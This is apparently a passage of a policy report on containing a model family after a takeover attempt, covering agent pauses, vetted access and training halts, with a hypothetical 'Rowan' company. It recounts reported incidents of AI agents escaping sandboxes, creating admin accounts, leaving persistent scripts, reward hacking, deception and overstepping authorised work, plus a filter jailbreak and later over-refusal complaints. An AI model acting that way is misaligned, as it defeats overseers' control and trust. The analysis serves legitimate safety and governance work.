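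A list of tools in a request is a reasonable clue that an agent sent it. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. For one leading model family, 55% of requests offered tools, and 46% of the model's replies ended by calling one. If Rowan's traffic were similar, refusing every request that offers tools would stop about half of it, including supervised uses such as a help desk whose staff use Rowan to look up orders and read every reply. The rule would also miss any customer who describes the tools in ordinary text and uses software to pick the commands out of the answer, which a competent programmer could set up in an afternoon.

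Other clues are weaker. Agents run at night and resend the same long history at each step, but so do some ordinary programs that summarise documents. No pattern in the requests can show whether a person is reading the replies. The company can ask customers to declare whether someone is, but some will make mistakes or lie.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their cloud platforms, so a company in Anthropic's position may need three other firms to apply the same restriction on the same day. Customers are better placed to pause agents, because they know which of their systems are agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole account, and blocks the credentials the agent was using. But this only works if each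 customer has bought such a switch and is willing to use it. People running downloaded copies of Rowan Mini are not obliged to do anything.

For the API, the practical choice is to refuse every request that gives the model tools, put a low hourly cap on the rest, and make exceptions for customers who can show that a person reads the output. This will stop a lot of harmless work in the first few days.

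### OpenAI's pause in its research clusters

OpenAI has taken a version of this step internally. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused inference by its most capable models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued.

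OpenAI's technical report dates the main containment measures:

- On 20 July staff shut down six containers that the agents had created, disabled 311 software repositories that they had used as message boards, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that they had made for themselves. OpenAI also blocked the ExploitGym test from running at all and moved research sandboxes into small virtual machines.
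- By 23 July staff had reported every job involving the research model's family as shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights.
- On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the research model, and to models derived from it.
- On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been getting little use.

The last entry is a warning for the Rowan company. OpenAI took more than a week to shut down a family model by model, even with the whole company working on the incident, and still missed a checkpoint. A rule about what jobs may do would cover a forgotten checkpoint if it applied to the clusters themselves and didn't rely on a list of models. OpenAI has since begun building a tool, which would have been useful on 20 July, to find and halt tests across the company by type of job, type of agent or task.

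OpenAI let the paused work resume in stages. It opened a narrower route for running code "fairly quickly", but its job-by-job review took weeks. Each job had to meet conditions on its environment, network access, instructions, monitoring and human review, and even lower-risk cybersecurity tests were not cleared automatically. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cybersecurity abilities, which put Astra's jobs under the strictest rules. On 18 August it reported that a significant number of them were still on hold and that safety and alignment work came first. On 26 August it described some research jobs as "slowly resuming".

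The order to stop took effect within days, but work had still not fully resumed five weeks later. OpenAI could review its jobs individually because they were its own. A company that has paused agents for millions of customers can't do that and would have to readmit them by category, perhaps starting with agents in isolated sandboxes, then those limited to a short list of permitted addresses. During the same weeks OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning, which is a separate step with a different purpose.

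### What a pause costs

Few people would notice at first if agents were paused. Fewer than 1% of the individuals who used ChatGPT or Codex in the four weeks to 11 June had used Codex, according to Johnston and colleagues. Among users with business accounts, the figure was 17.3%. But Codex produced 16.5% of the output that individuals received from the two products, measured in tokens, 63.3% of what businesses received and 99.8% of what OpenAI's own staff received. Most of the paper's team work for OpenAI, and it covers only that company's products, but the differences between the three groups are too large to be explained by how usage was measured.

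The figures also go out of date quickly. In functions such as law and recruiting at OpenAI, Codex's share rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in the spring. On OpenRouter, agents now use nearly five times as many tokens as people do, according to PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops*, and their use has grown about fourteenfold since February. But token counts overstate the money at stake, because more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter are text that the model has already processed, which developers sell at a discount.

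No company publishes the share of its revenue that comes from agents. The nearest figure for Anthropic is from Sacra, which reports that customers paying by usage supplied 79% of revenue, or $26.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Subscriptions supplied the rest. Usage revenue includes much non-agentic work, and subscriptions include Claude Code, so the share from agents could be higher or lower than 79%. A firmer but older figure is the revenue of Claude Code alone, which Anthropic put at over $2.5 billion a year in February, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives the whole company's rate that month as $14 billion, which makes Claude Code about 18% of the total. Revenue from agents that customers had built for themselves would add to that share.

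During a pause, Anthropic would still have to pay for its computing commitments and leases, $69.8 billion of which fall due in the year from 30 September. But it reported $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so a pause of a few weeks would hurt without threatening its survival. Losing customers would do more lasting damage. Many businesses already buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them, and some of the work they moved away during a pause would not return.

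Pausing agents inside the company slows its own engineering. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, that Claude now writes 90% of Claude's code. If the Rowan company is similar, pausing its internal agents would slow nearly all its software work, including the repairs needed after the incident. Its managers will want to exempt these agents, but the case for exempting them is the weakest because they are the closest to the weights.

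### Fallbacks and half-finished jobs

Customers whose agents are paused need a substitute. An older model from the same company is the most convenient, but it has to predate the fault. If the fault might have come from Rowan Base, no Rowan model is suitable. The previous generation is a better choice unless Rowan Base was trained on its outputs, in which case the fault may have started in that generation.

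Switching to another company's model avoids the problem of shared descent. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) advises business customers to weigh their ability to move work between providers alongside a model's performance. Switching takes preparation because the instructions and checks in a harness suit a particular model. A shortage of computing power could be the harder limit. Anthropic's filing says it has at times wanted more computing power than cloud providers would supply. If a large developer paused all its agents at once, its rivals might not have enough machines to take on the work.

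The remaining fallback is for people to do the work. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that a sample of individual users gave Codex. The share of those users who sent at least one task of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Stopping one such task leaves someone with a day's work, and a user with five agents may be left with a week's. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool, and some of them have probably never done the work by hand. A business that wants people to be able to take over has to keep them in practice, which costs money even when there is no emergency.

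Stopping an agent halfway can also do damage. Suppose Rowan Code is moving a hospital's appointments from one database to another when the pause takes effect, leaving half of them in each. A gentler method is to let the agent finish its current step, record its progress and hand over the work. That is reasonable for a sibling model that nobody has caught doing anything wrong. It is a bad idea for a model known to have attempted a takeover, because it gives the model a warning and time to act on it. The company has to stop that model at once, even if this does damage.

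The harness usually keeps a record of an interrupted job, so another model or a person can pick it up. But the suspect model wrote that record, so whoever takes over should check the actual files before trusting the model's summary. Otherwise they may carry out the next step of the suspect model's plan.

Some programs that an agent starts will keep running after the agent is paused. OpenAI's agents left a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. The script would have kept checking after the model was switched off, and anyone able to write to the dataset could have given it commands. A pause therefore has to include a search for scheduled jobs, new accounts and programs that the agents started on customers' machines.

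### What chat can still do

A pause does not affect the copy of Rowan Research on the rented servers, and Rowan Chat remains available to the public. A model with a hidden aim could argue for that aim in conversation, give bad advice to someone in a position of responsibility, or suggest code with a flaw that it could later exploit.

The last of these is plausible. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unsanctioned actions, most of them by Mythos 5. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), these included attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project and to create fake identities online. Those models acted through tools. A chatbot would need a person to paste the code in, but programmers routinely paste in code from chatbots.

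A serious objection to leaving chat running is that a model can still act through people who follow its answers. This is slower than using software tools, but people have wider permissions than any sandbox would allow, including access to bank accounts, colleagues and buildings. The pause may even increase this risk, because programmers who have lost Rowan Code will ask Rowan Chat for the same commands and run them by hand. Having a person read the answer also gives no protection when the target is the software that displays or stores it. OpenAI now requires isolation for programs that a model's output could compromise as they process it.

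Chat removes most of what made the July attack work. Those agents tried things, saw the results within seconds, tried again, and shared what they discovered with each other. A chatbot learns what happened to its code only if the user comes back and reports it, and one conversation normally has no access to the others. The company also holds the transcripts and can search them once it knows what to look for. These limits are a good answer to the fear of a fast takeover through chat, but a much weaker one to the fear of patient sabotage, where a single flaw in the right program may be enough and the model never needs to learn whether it worked.

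Whether Rowan Chat is safe to leave running depends largely on who is using it. A hostile model has very little opportunity to do harm when it helps a student with an essay. It has more when it helps an engineer at a power company, and the most when it helps the Rowan company's own security team. The company should therefore switch off any memory that Rowan Chat carries between conversations, and keep code written by the chatbot out of critical systems until someone has reviewed it. The staff investigating Rowan Research should not ask Rowan Chat for advice on the investigation.

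## Limiting access to vetted users

Besides restricting the Rowan models' tools and pausing agents, the company can limit who uses the models. It might close Rowan Chat and Rowan Code to the public and keep serving a few hundred hospitals, utilities and security firms whose identity and purpose it has checked.

AI companies already limit their strongest cybersecurity models to vetted users, so there are working procedures to copy. But those procedures are meant to keep dangerous models away from people who would misuse them, and after a takeover attempt the company has reason to fear what the model itself might do.

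### Who gets in

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Eight weeks later Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, looking for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

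OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, also admits individuals. In April OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to a secondhand summary, *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*. Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners. Google gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software, according to its announcement, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026).

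All three companies started with a small group and let more people in gradually. After a takeover attempt, the Rowan company would instead have to cut access from millions of users to a few hundred within a day or so. It could not check many applicants that quickly, so it would have to limit access to customers it had checked before the emergency.

### How the checks work

Individuals applying for access can verify their identity on OpenAI's website, while businesses apply through their OpenAI representative, according to the website Botcrawl. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes more extensive background checks on organisations that apply, covering their security history and record of ethical operations.

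The applicant's purpose then determines how much the model will do for them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's models on general sale block most cybersecurity work, and that since October approved professionals have been able to apply for three tiers of access with looser filters. Independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access. Business customers can also apply for Red Team Access and Specialized Access, the tier that Glasswing's members are joining.

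OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how responses differ by access level. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on a published software flaw and offered a defensive scanner instead. The version for vetted defenders wrote the attack but declined to run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which fewer customers could use, also agreed to run it. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable.

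OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a handful of customers in November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the model outperforms OpenAI's general-purpose Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. Researchers used it to build working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers.

Contracts set the rules for using the model inside an approved organisation. Google's partners may give access only to their own security teams. Each person needs a separate login, the organisation has to track what its staff do with the model, and nobody may share or resell the service.

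Logging lets the developer check that customers keep to these terms. In July, Anthropic required customers in its verification programme to let it retain their data, even those whose agreements normally barred it from keeping any. OpenAI has warned that it may limit access to its more permissive models where it cannot see how customers use them.

If the logs show abuse, the developer can close the account. This works better when users are verified, because an anonymous user can come back within minutes under a new email address. Closing the account does not recover anything the user has already obtained, such as a working attack program.

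### What vetting does about a misaligned model

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, mentions both attackers who use AI and AI systems that act beyond their intended boundaries. Vetting mainly reduces the danger from attackers. If Rowan Code has a hidden aim, it has the same opportunities to pursue that aim when working for an honest engineer who has passed every check as when working for a dishonest one.

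Copying the existing programmes could make things worse. Glasswing picked organisations because an attack on them would do enormous damage, and approved users often get a model with weaker filters. If Rowan Code served only such customers, it would be working where a hostile model could do the most harm. After an attempt, the company should choose users by how badly they need the model and how well they can supervise it, and leave all the filters on.

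Vetting users still helps indirectly against a misaligned model because fewer copies run, they are easier to monitor, and the people using them may notice problems.

The number of copies matters most if the fault shows up rarely and at random. If one session in ten million goes badly wrong, cutting use from 100 million sessions a day to 200,000 reduces the bad sessions from ten a day to about one every 50 days. But a model that is waiting for a good opportunity will not misbehave at random. It may do nothing wrong in a million conversations about homework, then act in the one session inside a power company, which still has access because it passed vetting. A dangerous group of agents can also be small by commercial standards. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and one big customer could run that many.

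Monitoring gets easier because staff can learn what is normal for each customer and call someone when a session looks odd. They could not read everything, though. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. Reading that much in a month would take roughly 60,000 people working eight hours every day. Automated monitors would still have to do most of the reviewing.

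Expert users are more likely to spot a strange network connection or a needless change to a log. Hugging Face noticed its own intruders, though the two organisations that Anthropic contacted after its incidents had not noticed theirs. But experts also use these models to get through more work than they could check. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) describes one analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen who reviewed 138 code repositories in twelve days, work that the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Someone covering more than eleven repositories a day has to accept much of the model's work without checking it. The AI company should therefore ask vetted users to slow down, even though most of them want the model so that they can work faster.

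Vetting users is worthwhile in some circumstances. In the first days, the company may not know whether Rowan Research acted on its own or an outsider steered it. If an outsider did, vetting addresses the cause directly. News of the attempt will also prompt people to try to make Rowan Code do the same thing, and vetting keeps most of them out. After a pause, the company can use its list of vetted customers to decide who gets agents back first.

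Vetting users does not affect Rowan Research, and it is a poor substitute for limiting Rowan Code's permissions. A vetted customer who runs Rowan Code all night with full access to a hospital's network is probably in more danger than an unvetted user who asks Rowan Chat for a recipe.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best-known case of a government trying to limit who could use a leading model. Only a small number of Glasswing partners could use Mythos, the version with fewer filters.

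The trouble began when Amazon researchers got around Fable's filters. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials about this. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests. The concern was misuse, and neither side suggested that Fable had pursued an aim of its own.

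| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both; Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services |
| Soon after | Fable 5 returns on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms |

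Anthropic received the order in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The order relied on export controls, the legal rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners. It applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

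CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. The partial ban became total because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. Checking their location would not have been enough, since the order covered a French engineer in Ohio but not an American in Paris. Many users do not log in to Anthropic's services. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that a company's internal tools and agents may send requests to a restricted model on behalf of foreign staff.

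Mythos went offline as well, although Anthropic had chosen each of its customers. It had vetted them as organisations, but that vetting did not establish the nationality of individual users. A list of approved users can support only the restrictions its makers anticipated.

#### The dispute over severity

Anthropic called the bypass narrow. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic later reproduced the exploit demonstration with all eight of the other models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This suggests that removing Fable did very little to hinder attackers.

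David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, gave a different account. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the safeguards, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". He added that playing down the problem was inconsistent with Anthropic's identity as an AI safety company. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics and that it had received only verbal evidence. The source who spoke to Fortune said that nobody had told the company of a national security threat beforehand. Amodei argued the point in several calls with senior officials, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem first.

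Both companies had interests in the outcome. Amazon had committed $13 billion to Anthropic and ran much of its computing, but also competed with it for business customers. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and the German broadcaster DW said the order could be a major setback to that plan. Still, the comparison with eight named models is specific enough for others to check. Sacks also had a point that a fix was feasible, since Anthropic built a filter for the technique in about two weeks, though it could hardly have done so in 90 minutes.

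#### The return

Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back five days before Fable, most likely because it had few customers and the government could approve them as a group. Lutnick's letter of 26 June credited the talks with "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article that discloses a tie to Amazon's board. International Glasswing partners had to wait longer for access than the approved American organisations.

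Fable returned with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding work more often. Within days, some users complained that Fable refused basic questions in biology and handled coding tasks worse than before. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they found both extraordinarily strong.

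Anthropic also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass is. It would score how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's discovery would score low on the gain over existing tools. The scale would be little use to the Rowan company, because it measures what a person can get out of a model and has no score for what a model does unasked.

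#### What to build beforehand

The Rowan company could end up in the position Anthropic was in on 12 June, when it wanted to restrict some users but could only switch off all of them. During the suspension, British MP Al Carns noted that hospitals had been using Fable when it became unavailable.

A practical way to prepare is to list the organisations that should keep their service and give them a separate route to the model, so that the company can close the public route without cutting them off. Any cloud platform that resells the model would need the same list. The company should then practise switching to restricted access. This is more practical than collecting passports from every user in advance, which would be intrusive, and the next emergency might require restricting access by something other than nationality.

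Anthropic now has something like a separate route for vetted users. On 30 November it made Mythos 5.2 available to verified US public-sector security teams in a region of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate. Anthropic did not present this as a response to June, but keeping that one region running would be much easier than checking every Claude user at short notice.

### How vetted programmes leak

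Even a small programme can let in the wrong people. By early June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public*, unauthorised users had got into Mythos once. An approved organisation may have thousands of employees and contractors, and one shared password is enough to let an outsider in. Since 1 June, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to adopt phishing-resistant logins. This makes a password much harder to steal but does not stop an approved employee from passing the model's answers to a friend.

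The developer knows less about users who arrive through a partner. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the model would soon be available inside partners' security tools. The developer then depends on the partner to check those users. Anthropic does not offer its Specialized Access tier through third-party platforms, which suggests that it sees this weakness too.

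Vetting doesn't affect copies already outside the company, such as the downloads of Rowan Mini. Outsiders can also make a partial copy by distillation, the method that produced Mini. OpenAI's *Security* news page for 30 September reports that OpenAI disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign. Closing the service to the public makes further distillation harder, but it doesn't affect models that people have already trained this way.

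Vetting also protects less against misuse once competitors catch up, because an attacker whom the Rowan company turns away can use another company's model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Competitors' progress matters less if the danger is a fault in the Rowan models themselves.

### The power of those who are let in

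Critics can fairly object that vetting favours firms that already have many advantages. Glasswing's launch partners included several of the world's largest technology companies and the largest American bank. SecurityWeek notes that Anthropic did not publish the list of organisations it added in June, and Quartz reports that the programme at first barred partners from sharing their findings outside it. This meant a partner could know about a flaw in widely used software while everyone else remained exposed.

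Vetting also gives the developer more power, because it decides who gets access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic left Britain's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time. A government body can't warn anyone about a model it hasn't been able to examine. After a takeover attempt, a developer could use the same control to keep its critics from seeing the evidence.

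Defenders of vetting reply that selling the same abilities to everyone would arm criminals before the flaws were fixed, and that small organisations with no security staff would suffer most. They can add that repairs help people who never had access, since a fix to Linux protects everyone who installs it. Some Glasswing members reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. But the benefit arrives slowly, and around the time of the June expansion SecurityWeek counted only 75 serious flaws that had been patched.

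The companies have also widened access. Anthropic relaxed its secrecy rule so that partners could share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public. In October it announced free security scans for open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. But a wider programme is harder to police. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need such tools, and no company can investigate that many applicants as closely as it investigated the first 50.

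The reply is strongest for cybersecurity, where one firm's repairs protect its neighbours. It is much weaker if the company limits the whole Rowan family to approved users. An approved law firm that drafts contracts twice as fast does nothing to help a competitor without access, which could lose its clients within a few months. A company that restricts access for all uses should therefore publish its admission criteria, let rejected applicants appeal, and set a date when the restriction ends unless the company can justify keeping it.

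An outside body could also decide which users get access. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation, with members from government and business, might be best suited to run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. In October users were still applying to Anthropic.

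## Halting further training of the model family

Rowan Research was still in training when it attempted a takeover, and it was helping to build the next generation of models. Limits on tools, agents and customers do not stop that work, so a company could restrict every model it sells and still train a more dangerous one from the same components.

### What a company can halt

Training covers several activities, often under different managers. To show what each kind of halt would stop, suppose the company has two more models. Rowan 2 is a planned larger successor whose training text will include millions of worked solutions written by Rowan Research. Willow is a small customer-service model that shares no weights with the Rowan models, but Rowan Chat grades its answers during training.

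| What the company halts | Models it reaches | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on existing models | Research, and updates to Code | Every model at its current checkpoint; work on Rowan 2 |
| Training of the successor | Rowan 2 | Further training of Research and Code |
| Fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples) and distillation | New versions of Chat, Code and Mini | Research's own training; outsiders' changes to Mini |
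| Use of Rowan models to write training data or mark answers | Rowan 2 and Willow | Training of both, with other data and other markers |

No halt reaches Rowan Base, because its training ended long ago.

Managers are most likely to overlook the last row, because the model being trained there may not be a Rowan model. During reinforcement learning, a grader, often another model, scores each attempt. If Rowan Chat gives slightly higher scores to answers that suit a hidden aim, training on those scores will push Willow toward such answers. Training on text written by a suspect model could have a similar effect. OpenAI plans to test models for misalignment even if they are used only as teachers for distillation, and to filter out model-written training data that could introduce or reinforce bad behaviour.

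### Existing copies and future ones

Halting training keeps the developer from building a more dangerous model later, but it does not change the weights of finished models. Rowan Code will behave as it would have without the halt, and so will the downloads of Mini and the copy of Research on the rented servers.

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how large that benefit could be. Staff reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. Agents probed the surrounding computer systems more often as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with agents on other tasks, became much more common.

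Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. One task asked an agent to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. The agent found a way to write files to where the original was stored, copied the original into its answer and received a high score. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post through a page with no control for doing so. It found that its browser had full administrator powers and used them to change the time. Each such reward makes the model more likely to use the same method again, so stopping the run earlier would probably have left OpenAI with a model less practised at breaking out.

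Halting reinforcement learning also removes one danger immediately, because models act through tools during this training. On 8 May, two months before the attack, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not reach. It tried to break through OpenAI's internal software store to get to the internet. That attempt failed, but agents in other training runs got through before the end of the month.

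Companies also use training to repair models, so if the company stops all training, Rowan Code keeps whatever fault it has and staff can't try out a correction. OpenAI allowed for this in the summer by continuing smaller-scale training to study its models' behaviour. The Rowan company would need a similar exemption, with somebody outside the training team approving each run, since almost any run can be described as safety work.

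### OpenAI's halts, July to October 2026

OpenAI stopped several things between July and October, for different reasons. No other company has publicly described halting further training of a model family in as much detail.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The container service in which models ran code during training | It came back with much tighter restrictions |
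| By 23 July | All jobs using the research model's family | Staff found and shut down one more checkpoint on 29 July |
| 25 July | All training and inference for the research model and models derived from it | OpenAI kept the weights locked away |
| Two weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | It resumed by 18 August |
| Summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
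| 7 August | Astra jobs that did not meet stricter security rules | Many were still waiting on 18 August; Astra went on sale in early September |
| 25 September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Training had resumed by 23 October |

OpenAI took its most thorough measures with the research model. It moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, deleted the available copies from where researchers had kept them, and began changing the encryption keys. But this unreleased model was easy to give up because only a few staff had used it.

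The two-week pause applied only to reinforcement learning on models intended for release, a narrower scope than headlines about halting AI training suggested. It gave staff time to attack their own research systems, strengthen them and extend monitoring. Some of the drop in training came from the loss of the container service, because teams had to rebuild their work for the new environment.

OpenAI held its largest run for longer to gather more evidence of alignment. It said in posts on 18 and 26 August that the run would wait while it used smaller training runs and tests to assess the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. It did not say what results would allow the run to resume, or when. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed training its most advanced models, but it is unclear whether that included this run. The terms for restarting the largest run would be the most useful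 precedent for the Rowan company, but they remain vague.

### Astra and its misbehaving relative

OpenAI faced the sibling problem in practice with Astra, its next flagship. Astra belonged to the same family as the internal model whose agents used leftover keys to regain administrator access on 19 July.

OpenAI did not cut off access to Astra. In its technical report, the company argues that the two models had different post-training (the training that follows the initial learning from text), "where much of a model's behavior is shaped". The company also said that Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

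The argument is reasonable if the fault came from reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's evidence about rising misconduct during training supports that. But models with different post-training can still share many of the same tasks, rewards and software. Astra's absence from the attack is also weak evidence of what it would have done, unless it had the same opportunity. A better test would be to run the July evaluation on Astra in a secure environment and compare the results with its relative's. The Rowan company should do the same with Code before relying on the differences between Code's training and Research's.

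OpenAI said it restricted Astra on 7 August because of what the model could do, not because of which models it descended from. In a statement republished by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California congressman, the company said Astra's early cybersecurity results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". According to Fortune, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, committed the company to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards.

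The pause that followed was partial, because Astra jobs that met the stricter rules could continue. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the finished model, GPT-6 Astra, launched in early September, about a month after the restrictions began. Sol and Luna versions of GPT-6 followed later that month.

### The September escape

On 20 September another internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026), the model was trying to answer a research question when it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. It used the gap to consult an outside chatbot.

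OpenAI's new monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. In August OpenAI had said that, after the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was in that class, the rule also failed. The Rowan company should practise stopping a training run, since a halt it has never practised may take hours to carry out.

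Five days after the escape, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It announced the pause a few hours after disclosing that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, calls it the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

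OpenAI will not resume training the model that escaped. It plans a new run with additional alignment improvements, so it treated the misbehaviour as a problem with the model as well as a network vulnerability.

OpenAI had resumed training by 23 October, after tightening security and barring internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline training environment with several layers of isolation, and a large effort to break it using the company's strongest models. Those models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

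Finding such holes before restarting is much better than finding them afterwards, as OpenAI had done in July. The method would be riskier for the Rowan company, whose strongest model is the one that attempted the takeover. A Rowan model with the same fault might report most of the holes and hide one. The company could use another company's model for this work, or at least to repeat it.

Better containment also doesn't show that a model has become better behaved. A company can meet every security condition for restarting training even if that training still rewards the behaviour that made the security necessary.

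### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to a company statement in Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the work a user had authorised and whether it truthfully reported what it had done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, attributes this account to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

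A newer version in one model family was more deceptive and more inclined to overstep than the version already on sale, which is the clearest public example of the danger that a training halt addresses. According to Gangwar, people expected the newer version to improve most at working without human help, which is also where overstepping does the most damage. Nobody has published evidence linking the fault to Astra's relative in July.

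Shelving a release is a weaker measure than halting training. It keeps the model from customers, but staff could still use the weights for research, for writing training data or as the starting point for the next version. After a takeover attempt, the Rowan company would have to explicitly rule out each of these uses.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it alone.

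### How much actually stopped

Sceptics have a good case that OpenAI's summer pause was short and partial. It lasted two weeks, and the flagship model reached customers about a month after the restrictions on it began. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were taking precautions but "neither is stopping", and that the leading companies had settled on the milder word "pacing".

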